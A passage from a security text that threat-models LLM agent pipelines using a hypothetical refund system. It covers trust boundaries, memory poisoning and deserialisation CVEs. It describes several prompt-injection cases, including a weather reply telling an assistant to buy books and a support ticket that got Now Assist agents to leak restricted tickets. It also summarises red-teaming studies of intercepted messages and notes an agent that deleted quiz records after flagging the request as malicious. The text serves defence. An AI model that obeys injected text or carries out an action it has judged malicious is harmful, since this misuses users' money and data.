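Brauchler's talk has a rule for how far to trust a model: "exactly as much as the least trusted input it receives". If T stands for the level of trust and x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>n</sub> are all the pieces of text in the model's context, the rule is:

T(context) = min(T(x<sub>1</sub>), …, T(x<sub>n</sub>))

A model inherits trust each time it receives a prompt, regardless of its name or maker, so the same model may deserve high trust in one call and very little in the next. Brauchler illustrates this with an assistant that can check the weather and buy products. When a user asks about the weather, the weather service replies that it is sunny and adds an instruction to buy a hundred copies of a book. The service can now influence an assistant that can spend the user's money.

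Sources can't always be ranked on a single scale of trust. A customer may know the correct delivery address and a staff member may know the refund policy, without either being more trustworthy in general. In such cases, the safe rule is to allow the model only those actions that every source of its input may take. David C recommends a similar principle, that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose information it processes. This principle came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista.

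Applied strictly, the rule would give the Assessor no more access to company files than the customer has, because the Assessor reads text that the customer has influenced. Brauchler accepts this consequence and says that models exposed to untrusted data should neither read nor write sensitive resources. Applying the rule means assuming that the worst input takes full control of the model. This is useful for deciding where a boundary belongs, but it would overstate the chance that any particular attack succeeds.

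### A test for placing boundaries

An analyst can combine these ideas by asking four things about each flow: who can write or influence the data, what the receiver is allowed to do, who operates each end, and whose data the receiver holds. The flow crosses a trust boundary if any of the following conditions is true.

- **Influence.** Someone who can shape the data is not allowed to do what the receiver can do or cause with it.
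- **Operation.** Different organisations, or teams with different security policies, run the two ends.
- **Disclosure.** One party's data reaches a component whose output another party can read or steer, and that other party has no right to see the data.

Let W be the set of people who can shape the data in a flow, M(w) the set of actions that person *w* may take, and P the set of actions that the receiver can take or cause. Under the influence condition, the flow crosses a boundary if P contains any action missing from M(w) for at least one person *w* in W. This is the rule of the least trusted input, applied to sets of permissions instead of a single trust level.

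The analyst finds W by following the arrows backwards to every person who could have affected the text, and P by following them forwards to every action that could result. Brauchler does much the same with a table of sources, where a model's input comes from, and sinks, where its output is used. The analyst then looks for an attacker who controls a source and wants to reach a sink.

### The refund pipeline recounted

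The test finds more crossings than the three that a single perimeter would leave.

| Flow | Who can shape the data | Crosses? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, customer to Extractor | Customer | Yes | The customer is outside the shop |
| 2, 5 and 7, stages to shared state | Customer, through the models; staff, for 5 and 7 | Depends | A stage may be able to replace other stages' results |
| 3, shared state to Assessor | Customer | Yes | The Assessor can read company files and recommend a refund |
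| 4, company files to Assessor | Staff | Yes | The customer can influence the Assessor and receives its reasons |
| 6, shared state to Reviewer | Customer and staff | Yes | The Reviewer can approve a refund |
| 8, shared state to Payer | Customer and staff | Yes | The Payer can send money |
| 9, Payer to payment provider | Customer and staff | Yes | Another company runs the provider |
| 10, Payer to customer | Customer and staff | Yes | Text leaves the shop and may contain company information |
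| 11–14, stages to run log | Customer and staff | No | The log triggers no action and only staff read it |

Whether the three uncertain flows cross a boundary depends on how the shop configures the shared state. If any stage can write to any slot, all three do, bringing the total to 10 of 14 flows. A misled Assessor could then change the payment details in the claim record, and the Reviewer would not detect the change because it reads only the recommendation. Even the Extractor could write an approval in the decision slot, where it would remain if the Reviewer failed to write a decision.

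Letting each stage write only to its own slot reduces the number to seven. The customer's words still enter the store, but they can do harm only when another stage reads them, and the analyst examines them at that point. Of the 80 questions in the full list, 47 remain with the single perimeter, 68 with open slots and 59 with restricted slots. Restricting the slots therefore removes nine questions as well as a weakness.

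The result for the run log assumes that a stage can add its own entries without changing other stages' entries, and that no model reads the log. If the shop later has a model summarise the log each week and adjust the refund policy, the flow from the log to that model would cross a trust boundary, because it would give the customer's text a new route to a component that can change the policy.

### Boundaries named by the form of the data

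The alert system published by Koutidis and colleagues is a four-stage pipeline whose boundaries are labelled with the kind of data that crosses them. In their threat model, the attacker controls at least one source of log entries, so the LLM's input is hostile from the start.

| Stage | What it does | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Programs on the company's computers gather events | Host events, including text an attacker may have written |
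| Incident shaping | A central manager combines related events | A structured incident with a severity score |
| Screening | A proxy checks what enters and leaves the analyst model | A recommended action and its target |
| Execution | The manager fills in a command template | A command from an approved set |

The trust boundaries fall between the monitored computers, the manager, the proxy, the model's provider and the component that carries out commands. An analyst using the classic definition would probably draw most of the same boundaries, because they separate different systems. By labelling each boundary with the form of the data that crosses it, the analyst also records what the receiver can expect, and can then compare Φ(A) with R(A) at each crossing.

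The analyst model picks an action from a closed list of six, such as blocking an internet address or quarantining a file, and supplies the target. It never writes commands. The manager confirms that the action is on the list and that the target has the right format, then checks the finished command for forbidden programs and characters. Shostack's term for this kind of restriction is "attenuation", which means making something less powerful. In his example, programs exchange messages instead of scripts because a script would give the sender too much power over the receiver.

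In a live test with 54 simulated alerts, the model recommended 41 actions. Thirty-six correctly called for blocking the attacker's address. One was meant to stop a process, but its target was wrong and incorrectly formatted, so the manager would have refused to send the command. The other four called for blocking an address when the right response was to disable a user account. None of the 41 commands ran, because the test required manual approval for all of them.

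Koutidis and colleagues conclude that the design kept both kinds of error contained. That conclusion is convincing for the malformed target but less so for the wrong choices, which were valid entries on the list and would have passed every automatic check. The list also includes deleting files and disabling users. If an attacker got the model to name an innocent computer or employee, a well-formed command could still cause an outage.

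### Hard cases

The shop might run the Assessor and the Reviewer on the same model with different instructions. They are still two processes with a boundary between them as long as each call starts with a separate context, because the trust rule applies to each context according to the text it receives. If the shop asks for the recommendation and the approval in one continuous conversation, both tasks share a context and there is no boundary between them. Even with separate contexts, a story that persuades the model as the Assessor may well persuade it again as the Reviewer.

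Brauchler shows how to use such a split well. In his example, a shopper wants a raincoat, and a model with few permissions reads the product reviews, which strangers wrote. The model that can make purchases receives only a product identifier, not the reviews, and the shopper confirms the order.

**A summariser in between.** Suppose the shop adds a stage that summarises the claim record before the Assessor reads it. The summary may omit an attack, but it may also preserve it, particularly if the attack sounds like a relevant reason to pay. The customer can still influence the text, so the flow to the Assessor still crosses a trust boundary. The new stage may even make matters worse by hiding the text's origin, since the Assessor now receives a neutral account in the company's own style.

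Suppose the Extractor may output only one of five labels (damaged, late, incorrect, unwanted or "other") and ordinary code rejects anything else. Each output then carries at most log<sub>2</sub> 5, or about 2.3 bits, which is too little for an instruction or a story. Brauchler recommends the same for numbers, selections from a list and other data that isn't free text. Asking for these labels in the prompt would not be enough, because the model might still output something else.

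The customer can still trick the model into choosing the wrong label. This gains them nothing if each label only starts a different kind of claim, because they could have chosen the same option on a web form, but it could get them money if "damaged" triggers an automatic refund. Limiting a model to a short list of labels is most useful early in a pipeline, before the important decision, because a later stage like the Reviewer already has only two possible outputs and one of them releases the money.

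*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) generalises this into a rule that the trust boundary should sit as close to the raw input as possible, with everything beyond it checkable by machine. The model proposes an action in a fixed format, and a small program decides whether to allow it. In a test on a file system, this design blocked 67% of the unsafe actions Koomullil injected and no harmless ones, while a list of forbidden patterns blocked 28% of the unsafe actions. The design missed his target of 95% because the program's conditions did not cover every unsafe action. His rule would suit the refund pipeline where a claim fits into fixed fields, but an honest customer with an unusual problem needs somewhere to explain it.

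**A human approver.** The shop could have an employee confirm each refund before the Payer acts. The flow to the employee crosses a boundary, since the customer can shape the explanation on the screen and the employee has authority that the customer lacks. A convincing but false explanation could mislead the employee. The approval crosses another boundary on its way to the Payer, and it may not match the payment that will take place. Brauchler gives the example of a person who agrees to accept a friend request while the system transfers funds. Ordinary code should therefore show the employee the exact amount and account, and the Payer should refuse to pay if either changes after approval.

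The healthcare study put its Task Planner and Task Executor in the same zone and treated the flows between them as secure. By the influence condition, this is safe only if everyone who can affect the plan is allowed to do everything the Executor can do. A patient's question can affect the plan, so if the Executor can fetch every patient's records, the flow between the Planner and Executor crosses a boundary. If ordinary code limits the Executor to records the current user may see, that reason for a boundary no longer applies. But the Executor also brings in outside information, and anyone who can write that information can influence the next step of the plan, so the analyst would have to check whether they, too, are allowed to do everything the Executor can do.

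## Tampering with intermediate results

STRIDE defines tampering as changing data or code without the right to do so. In a pipeline, an intermediate result can be false although nobody has touched it since a stage wrote it, so the analyst has to look for interference in more places than the store and the connections. There are three forms:

- **Direct change.** The attacker alters a result after a stage has written it, either in the shared state or on the way to the next stage.
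- **Misled stage.** The attacker supplies input that leads a stage to write a false result itself.
- **Altered guidance.** The attacker changes something a stage relies on, such as its prompt, a tool description or a reference file.

Each form can affect each of the refund pipeline's intermediate results.

| Result | Direct change | Misled stage | Altered guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim record | An intruder in the shared state replaces the customer's account number | Text in the PDF leads the Extractor to record £400 when the receipt shows £40 | Someone edits the Extractor's prompt so that it stops recording purchase dates |
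| Recommendation | An intruder changes "reject" to "pay" | The Assessor believes the customer's story and recommends a refund | Someone edits the company files to allow returns for three years instead of 30 days |
| Approval | Another stage writes "approved" in the decision slot | The Reviewer finds the quoted reasons persuasive and approves | Someone edits the Reviewer's prompt so that it approves everything under £500 |

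These forms of tampering require very different access. To change a result directly, an attacker needs access to the store or the connection. Altering the guidance usually requires a staff account or a compromised supplier, and the change affects every claim until somebody notices. To mislead a stage, an attacker only needs to send an e-mail.

### When every byte is intact

Suppose the Extractor has been misled into recording £400. It writes the record to its own slot, as it is allowed to, and the Assessor reads exactly what the Extractor wrote. Let *t* be the record an accurate reading of the receipt would produce, *m* the record the Extractor writes, and *m′* the record the Assessor reads.

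- After a direct change, *m* = *t* but *m′* ≠ *m*.
- After the Extractor is misled, *m′* = *m* but *m* ≠ *t*.

An integrity check compares *m′* with *m*, so it detects the direct change but misses the misled Extractor's false record, which leaves the two equal. To catch that record, the shop would need information about *t* from another source. Altered guidance also leaves *m′* equal to *m*, but it changes the prompt or file itself, which the shop can compare with an approved copy.

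A misled stage fits elevation of privilege better than spoofing, though the choice isn't obvious. The customer isn't allowed to write claim records but has in effect written one, and the 1999 memo's definition of elevation of privilege already covers such cases. Spoofing fits less well because the Extractor did write the record, so the Assessor is right about the sender, even though the customer's words arrive under the Extractor's name. However, elevation of privilege describes what the attacker gains, and some attackers gain no powers, for example if they only want the Extractor to garble a record.

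Published analyses tend to classify prompt injection as tampering. The healthcare study treats it as tampering with the model, and *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does much the same for agents that run on a user's own computer. The latter paper splits tampering into untrusted text that enters a prompt or the agent's memory and untrusted data that steers a tool or the loading of an add-on. Different components are at fault in each case, and a rule written to find one kind of flaw would miss the other.

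The best entry for the false £400 record is therefore tampering with the Extractor, a process, plus elevation of privilege wherever the record triggers an action the customer isn't allowed to take. The element matters more than the STRIDE category because it suggests the remedy. An analyst who files the threat under tampering with the shared state will probably recommend signatures or tighter access to the store and consider the threat dealt with, although neither would stop it.

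A customer can also edit the receipt before sending it. The Extractor then accurately copies £400 from a false document, and no part of the pipeline has malfunctioned. This is ordinary fraud, and training the model to resist injection would not prevent it. Comparing the amount with the shop's own sales records would catch both an edited receipt and a wrong amount caused by injection.

### Memory poisoning

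Memory poisoning means getting false or malicious text into a store that later runs will read. Suppose the Assessor has a long-term memory for lessons from past claims. A customer writes that the shop stopped asking for receipts in March, and the Assessor saves this as a lesson. That customer's claim may still fail, but the lesson now enters the Assessor's prompt for other people's claims. Zhang and colleagues trace the weakness to the code that writes to memory and the code that later builds prompts from it.

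*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) sets a stricter precondition in its attack trees for the healthcare assistant, where an attacker must compromise the orchestration workflow before poisoning shared memory. That is reasonable for a direct change to the assistant's store of intermediate results. It is too strict for the refund example, because the Assessor saves the lesson through its normal route and the customer doesn't need to compromise anything first. An analyst who adopted the precondition might overlook attacks by customers.

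The shop could keep a separate memory for each customer, so that a false lesson affects only the claims of the person who planted it. But the Assessor could then no longer learn anything general, which was the memory's purpose.

### Saved state that runs as code

Besides changing a refund, someone who controls saved state may be able to run code inside the orchestrator without having to persuade any model. A framework saves a checkpoint by converting the program's objects into bytes (serialisation), and resumes the run by rebuilding the objects from those bytes. The attack may be possible if the bytes can also name a type of object to build or a function to call.

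LangGraph's checkpoint library had a flaw of this kind, CVE-2025-64439. According to OSV's *GHSA-wwqv-p2pp-99h5* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, the library normally saved state in a binary format called msgpack. If malformed text made that fail, the library fell back on a JSON format whose loader could rebuild custom objects, and a crafted object could make the loader run arbitrary Python code. An attacker could exploit this without database access by getting crafted data into the state that the application saved. The refund pipeline would have been exposed if a customer could control the structure of the claim record as well as the text in its fields. Version 3.0.0 restricts the loader to an approved list of object types and deprecates saving in the JSON format.

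A flaw in langchain-core, the library that LangChain's other tools depend on, let a misled model cause similar trouble. LangChain marks its saved objects with a reserved key. Its saving functions did not escape that key in ordinary data, so the loader treated data containing it as a LangChain object. OSV's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026), an attacker could extract secrets, such as passwords for other services, from the program's environment. The attacker could also create objects of types that LangChain trusted, some of which contact the network or handle files as soon as they are created.

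The usual route was through a model's reply. A prompt injection can influence the reply's metadata fields, which features such as streaming then save and reload automatically. A single text prompt could therefore trigger the flaw, according to Cyata, the security company that discovered it. An application was at risk even if it loaded only data it had saved itself, which many developers would consider safe. The fix escapes the key, limits which objects the loader may build and stops it from loading secrets by default.

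To exploit two more LangGraph flaws, published in 2026, an attacker must control the checkpoint bytes themselves. GitLab's *CVE-2026-28277* (2026) describes a flaw in msgpack loading, and its *CVE-2026-48775* (2026) describes one in JSON loading. Both entries treat the flaws as defence-in-depth issues, since anyone who can rewrite checkpoints has already caused a serious incident, and both report no known attacks.

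An attacker may not need to alter the database, though. *From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026), a report for the security firm Check Point, combines the msgpack flaw with a SQL injection in LangGraph's checkpoint store for SQLite, a lightweight database. If an application let users filter the history of saved states, an attacker could craft a filter that added a forged row to the query results. LangGraph loaded the row as a checkpoint and ran the attacker's code. In a data flow diagram, this is tampering with the flow from the store to the process, so inspecting the database afterwards would show no altered rows.

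LangChain fixed the SQL injection in December 2025, three months before the msgpack flaw. This may be why GitLab's March entry reports no practical route to an attack in existing deployments. The combined attack worked only on servers that a team ran itself and had not updated. LangChain's own hosted service uses a different database and was not vulnerable.

| Flaw | What the attacker must control | Possible result of loading | Fixed in |
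|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-64439 | Data that the application saves in a checkpoint | Arbitrary code runs | langgraph-checkpoint 3.0.0 |
| CVE-2025-68664 | Structured data, including fields of a model's reply | Secrets leak, or unintended objects are created | langchain-core 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 |
| CVE-2026-28277 | Checkpoint bytes in the store or in a query's results | Arbitrary code runs | langgraph 1.0.10 |
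| CVE-2026-48775 | Checkpoint bytes in the store | Code may run | langgraph-checkpoint 4.1.1 |

General-purpose code scanners miss many flaws in agent software. Zhang and colleagues wrote special rules for two scanners and tested them on 217 published flaws in OpenClaw, a popular agent. The rules raised the share of flaws found from 21.7% to 66.8% with one scanner and from 13.8% to 75.1% with the other. On live code, the rules produced so many doubtful warnings that people had to sort through them by hand.

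### Experiments with altered messages

Attackers can also do a lot of damage by changing only the messages passed between models. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests an attacker that intercepts the messages sent to one victim agent. The attacker, itself a language model, reads each intercepted message, judges how well its previous instruction worked, and sends the victim a new instruction. It knows the group's task but not how the agents are connected or which models they use, and it cannot alter any other agent, message or tool.

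Depending on the run, the attacker tried to make the system either refuse to work or produce a specific wrong output. The wrong output was a shifted answer letter in multiple-choice science questions or, in a computer program, an extra function that scans the names of a user's files. He et al. built the groups in two frameworks, AutoGen and Camel, and connected the agents in four ways. The table gives the attacker's success rates, averaged over both frameworks and the relevant sets of tasks.

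| Connection between agents | Wrong answer letter | Extra function in code | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: each agent passes its work to the next | 85% | 97% | 92% |
| Tree: lower agents confer, then report upwards | 47% | 92% | 83% |
| Complete: every agent talks to every other | 59% | 95% | 90% |
| Random connections | 51% | 77% | 78% |

The chain did worst in every column. Each agent in a chain receives only its predecessor's message, so no other agent can contradict that message. Discussion helped most against wrong answer letters, which are easy to notice. The extra function left the program working, so the other agents had less reason to object.

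Attacks on later messages succeeded more often. In the fully connected AutoGen group, the attack's success rate on biology questions rose from 43.9% to 95.3% when the victim was the last of the three agents instead of the second. If the same holds for the refund pipeline, which is also a chain, the recommendation on its way to the Reviewer needs more protection than the claim record.

He and colleagues also attacked two systems that imitate a software company. MetaGPT, a chain, produced the attacker's function in at least 75.7% of cases, whichever agent was the victim. In ChatDev, the attack never worked through the chief executive or the product chief, but it succeeded in 45.4% to 69.3% of cases through the technology chief or the programmer. He and colleagues attribute ChatDev's resistance to its fixed goal and output for each phase of work. This is some evidence for strict output formats,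 but the chief executive and product chief took no direct part in the coding, which could explain much of the difference.

These rates apply to an attacker who can already intercept messages, so they do not measure how often such attacks would occur. He et al. used only GPT models, mostly GPT-4o, which is now several generations old. Stronger models in the group resisted better, but a stronger attacking model also did more harm. The comparison between structures is therefore more likely than any single percentage to hold today.

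In *MESA*, Li, Domico and colleagues (2026) studied which connections between agents matter most. They corrupted messages in eight arrangements of agents with five open-weight models, usually on one connection at a time. They counted an attack as successful if the system's result was right without the corruption and wrong with it. On average, the top 20% of connections accounted for more than half of the successful attacks.

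To find these connections in advance, Li and colleagues examine the network's structure and run two tests on ordinary tasks. They remove a connection in one test, and in the other they keep it but replace its messages with uninformative filler. If accuracy drops sharply, the system depends on that connection. In a customer service system, the top 10% of connections in the resulting ranking carried 33.9% of successful attacks, compared with 15.5% for a random selection. A detector placed on a fifth of the connections stopped 32.2% of attacks when the ranking determined its placement and 14.0% when it did not, so most attacks still succeeded either way. The ranking would help less in the refund pipeline, where every hand-off lies on the only route to the payment.

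A receiver's chance of noticing a false message depends on what else it can look at. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) compares an orchestrator that can search the source material itself with one whose only evidence is a weaker model's output. The Reviewer is like the second orchestrator, since it reads only the recommendation. A model may also notice a problem and proceed anyway. In one run of *TAMAS* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on groups of agents, an agent flagged a request to delete all quiz records as potentially malicious and then carried it out.

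### Schema checks, hashes and signatures

According to the survey *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), messages between agents typically have no cryptographic authentication, so a receiver has no technical way to tell an altered message from a real one. Several controls can provide a way, but each proves something fairly narrow.

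A **schema check** is ordinary code that rejects any result whose fields, types or ranges are not permitted. Like the earlier format check on the claim record, it proves only that the result has the right form. The check is much stronger if the code also looks up the order and rejects any claim above the price paid. The customer cannot influence the sales records, so this lookup tests the result against outside evidence about *t*. The lookup fails if the records are wrong or do not cover the disputed fact, such as whether the parcel arrived damaged.

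A **hash** is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. The Extractor's code computes the fingerprint H(*m*) when it writes the claim record, and the Assessor's code computes H(*m′*) when it reads the record. If the two match, the record almost certainly has not changed in between. This assumes that an attacker who changes the record cannot also replace the fingerprint, but they could if any stage can write to any slot in the shared state.

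A **digital signature** removes that weakness with a pair of keys. The Extractor's code signs the fingerprint with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but not create one. A valid signature proves that a holder of the private key signed exactly those bytes. It fails in several situations:

- An attacker steals the key, or several stages share it.
- The stages run in one program, where code belonging to one stage can use another stage's key.
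- An attacker reuses a genuine record from an earlier claim. The signed data should therefore include the claim number and the time.

The signature lets the Assessor verify only that the Extractor produced the record, not that its content is true. If text in the PDF misleads the Extractor, its code still signs the false record. Li and colleagues likewise note that authentication cannot establish whether the sender has been compromised. A signature could even do harm if the Assessor's prompt described signed records as "verified", because the model might then examine them less carefully.

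For the refund pipeline, restricting each stage to its own slot would prevent much the same direct changes as signatures, with less effort. Signatures become more useful when results leave the program, for example through another company's server. *MIRROR* (2026) proposes an alternative for messages that pass through such intermediaries. It argues that managing private keys is a burden for agent frameworks, whose components tend to leak what is in their context. Its method uses several routes and relies on agreement among them. The routes must be independent, since an attacker who controls enough of them can supply the same false message on each. A compromised agent can also defeat the method by sending a false message in the first place.

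### Signed manifests

When a stage uses a tool, an attacker may alter its request before the tool receives it. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns every request into a signed document called a manifest. The manifest, M = (M<sub>u</sub>, M<sub>m</sub>, τ), contains the details visible to the user, the details of the tool and its permitted scope, and a timestamp. If the refund pipeline used this system for payments, it would work as follows.

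1. Code writes the payment request as a manifest in a standard format, so that equivalent requests always have the same hash.
2. A policy program tests the manifest against rules r<sub>1</sub> to r<sub>k</sub>, such as a maximum amount and a time limit. It signs the manifest only if every rule is satisfied.
3. Before paying, the tool's side verifies the signature.
4. The system adds the accepted manifest to a log in which later changes are detectable.
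5. It exports evidence for auditors.
6. It records measurements such as the time each check took.

In tests with up to 50,000 manifests, the system rejected over 98.7% of those that were expired, malformed, replayed or against policy. Verification took at most 9.4 milliseconds on small devices. Jamshidi and colleagues also give an upper limit on an attacker's chance of success:

P<sub>attack</sub> ≤ 2<sup>−λ</sup> + ε/T + 2<sup>−κ</sup>

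The first term is the chance of forging a signature, and the last is the chance of defeating the hash or the log. Both are negligible with modern methods. In the middle term, T is how long a manifest is valid and ε is the timing uncertainty. This term shrinks as T grows, but a longer validity period gives an attacker more time to reuse a manifest. The term seems to cover only errors at the edge of the period, so the system also needs to keep a record of which manifests it has already executed.

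The limit assumes that the signing key is secure and that nobody has compromised the program running the model. It also applies only to the manifest. If the Reviewer wrongly approves a £400 refund and the policy allows refunds up to £500, the system will still sign the payment request correctly.

Signing a request does not protect the tool descriptions that the model read before making it. To protect those, the shop could store a hash of each description when an employee reviews it and refuse to use the tool if its description no longer matches the hash. This would detect later changes, but not malicious wording that the employee overlooked.

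### Attestation across several hops

A company that uses a provider's models may reach them through a gateway that adds instructions, removes private data or reformats replies. Any such change invalidates an ordinary signature, even if the change is legitimate. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a way to attest to the whole sequence of changes.

The client's software hashes the request it sends. The provider hashes its reply and signs the two hashes together, which ties the reply to the request. A gateway that rewrites the request adds a signed receipt linking the hash before the change to the hash after it, and similar receipts cover changes to the reply. The client can then check the whole sequence. It also chooses how much of the request to protect, since some gateways legitimately add fields such as tracking numbers.

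Many models send their replies in chunks, so Guan links the chunks with a chain of hashes:

chain<sub>i</sub> = SHA-256(chain<sub>i−1</sub> ‖ H<sub>i</sub>)

H<sub>i</sub> is the hash of chunk *i* together with its position, ‖ joins two pieces of data, and SHA-256 is a standard hash function. The starting value depends on the request. If an intermediary drops, adds or reorders a chunk, the final value changes and the client's check fails.

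An audit cited by Guan identified 17 unofficial services that claimed to offer well-known companies' models, and 45.83% of the endpoints it evaluated failed a test of the model's identity. A reply signed by the official provider would at least show that the provider vouched for it. But a dishonest provider can sign any reply, and AEX does not prove which model weights produced it, whether the provider added a hidden prompt, or whether a gateway's declared change was reasonable. Guan has tested a prototype only in local simulations, so its performance in a working pipeline is unknown.

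### Machine-checked certificates

A machine-checked certificate, unlike a signature, concerns the content of a result. Koomullil, whose file-system test was described earlier, uses the proof-checking language Lean to verify that a result satisfies a stated condition. One kind of certificate checks a text against its sources. The system divides the text into claims and classifies each as supported, contradicted, both (disputed) or neither. If contradicted and disputed claims carry too much weight, it withholds the text.

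This addresses a weakness of scores that count only support. Koomullil gives the example of a medical recommendation that scores 95% for support even though the drug's label contradicts one of its claims. In a test on HotpotQA, a set of questions with source passages, the certificate caught every contradiction he inserted and wrongly blocked 6.4% of answers. A simpler method based on text similarity wrongly blocked 26.6% when set to catch them all. He had revised the hypotheses over several versions of the test, so replication on other data would be valuable.

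In the refund pipeline, such a certificate could block a recommendation to refund £400 based on a receipt that shows £40. Lean would check the arithmetic and the final decision, but not whether the division into claims was accurate or whether a passage contradicted a claim. A model typically makes those judgments, and the customer's text may mislead it too. Koomullil lists these judgments as assumptions of the certificate.

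He also derives a limit on how far small changes can grow along a pipeline. Each stage *i* has a margin m<sub>i</sub>, the largest change in its input that leaves its decision the same, and a gain g<sub>i</sub>, the factor by which it magnifies a change. The pipeline as a whole can tolerate an initial change of size

B = min<sub>i</sub> (m<sub>i</sub> / ∏<sub>j<i</sub> g<sub>j</sub>)

If three stages each have a margin of 0.4 and a gain of 2, they allow initial changes of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 respectively, so B is the smallest of these, 0.1. This limit is useful against slight rewording but offers little protection from an attacker who can replace a whole message, since that change can be large.

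A certificate is also only as reliable as its sources. If an intruder has changed the return period in the company files from 30 days to three years, a recommendation to refund a two-year-old purchase agrees with the files and passes. The shop can guard against this with signatures, by having the responsible manager sign each version of the policy and having the Assessor's code load only signed versions. A signature can't establish the amount on a receipt, but it is enough for the return period because the manager decides what that is.

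## False identity and misused privilege between stages

Confirming which stage asked for a payment establishes much less than confirming a manager's signature on the returns policy, because a genuine stage may be repeating a false claim or asking for something nobody authorised.

In a pipeline, spoofing is usually a means of elevating privilege. An attacker would pose as the Reviewer because the Payer sends money when the Reviewer approves. An analyst can therefore look for both threats together by asking three questions about every hand-off that leads to an action.

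| Question | Example of a failure in the refund pipeline | STRIDE category | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which stage sent this? | The Extractor writes "approved" in the decision slot, and the Payer takes it for the Reviewer's decision | Spoofing | Slot permissions or a signature |
| Is what it says about its authority true? | The recommendation mentions a manager's consent that no manager gave | Spoofing, here of the manager | The shop's own record of managers' approvals |
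| Is the requested action permitted? | The Payer sends £400 for a £40 purchase | Elevation of privilege | Sales records and a payment policy, checked by code |

A good answer to one question doesn't settle the others. The real Reviewer may believe the story about the manager, and a manager who really did consent may have had no right to approve £400. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between authentication (who is asking) and authorisation (whether they may do what they ask). An agent can hold a valid credential and still lack the authority for a particular request.

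### The confused deputy

Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers using its compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. When a customer named that file for the debugging output, the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write there.

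Nobody had impersonated anyone, and the code that wrote the output had been correct until Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the customer and Tymshare, because the compiler could not indicate which one it was using when it opened a file. Checking the file name would not have helped much, because some customers had good reasons to write in other directories and the list of sensitive files kept changing. Tymshare added a command for choosing between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

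The refund pipeline has two potential confused deputies. The shop gives the Payer the power to send money, but the amount and account number come from a record that the customer has shaped. The shop also gives the Reviewer the power to approve, but the text it judges comes partly from the customer. A programmer can make the Payer keep the shop's authority separate from the customer's input because the Payer is ordinary code, but can't guarantee this for the Reviewer, which is a model.

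Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and gives its holder permission to use it. The customer would have given the compiler a capability for an output file, which the compiler could not have confused with its permission to write in its own directory. Similarly, when a customer buys a £40 lamp, the shop's sales system could create a capability to return up to £40 to the card used to pay. If the Payer could use only such capabilities, a false amount of £400 or a substituted account number in the claim record would have no effect. A dishonest customer could still get £40 back for an undamaged lamp, because the capability limits the payment but does not verify the claim.

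### A weaker agent recruits a stronger one

Aaron Costello of the security firm AppOmni demonstrated a confused deputy in Now Assist, a commercial product whose agents help staff handle support tickets and other records (The Hacker News, November 2025). He used two of the product's standard agents, both available only to an administrator. One read and summarised tickets, and the other could read, create and change records.

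An ordinary user could create tickets but not read other people's. In a ticket's description, this user told any agent reading it to copy a restricted ticket's contents into the same ticket, with help from other agents if necessary. When the administrator had the first agent process the ticket, that agent recruited the second, which copied the restricted text to where the user could read it. The product's protection against prompt injection was on during this test and during others in which Costello got agents to make a user an administrator and to send data out by e-mail.

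Default settings made the recruitment possible. The standard model supported discovering other agents, agents deployed in the same channel automatically joined the same team, and each agent became discoverable once published. The agents also ran with the privileges of the person who started the task, not those of the person who wrote the ticket.

Brauchler recommends tying every tool call to the user's permissions, but that check would have passed here because the administrator was allowed to read both tickets. Such a check limits the user but not other people whose text the model reads. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend considering the record of who delegated authority to whom together with the record of where the content came from. In this case, the administrator delegated the authority, but the instructions came from the ordinary user.

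Definitions of the confused deputy differ on this point. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) requires that the authenticated user who started the task may not access the target, while the agent may:

(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R

R is the set of permitted pairs. This definition covers an employee who asks an assistant for everyone's salary, but excludes the Now Assist case because the administrator had access. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) has a broader definition, in which injected content makes an agent use its legitimate authority for an attacker's goal. The broader definition is more useful for threat modelling and is consistent with the influence condition for trust boundaries, which counts everyone who can shape the data.

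ServiceNow, which makes Now Assist, told AppOmni that the agents were behaving as intended, and updated its documentation. AppOmni also found CVE-2025-12420, a flaw that let people without an account impersonate legitimate users. According to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*, on 30 October 2025 the company fixed most of the systems it hosts, and it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. A patch could remove this flaw because it was plain spoofing, but the recruitment problem came from features working together as designed, so each customer had to decide which agents should be able to call on which others.

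AppOmni recommends putting agents with different duties in separate teams and requiring a person to approve powerful actions. It sells software that monitors agents, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour. The refund pipeline runs its stages in a fixed order, which prevents this kind of recruitment, though using a model as the orchestrator could make it possible again.

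### Agent identity in the A2A protocol

Agents run by different organisations need a way to identify each other. In Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google released in 2025, each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that describes its skills, address and login requirements. An orchestrator reads the cards to decide which agent should do a task. The publisher can sign the card so others can check its origin, but the protocol doesn't require this.

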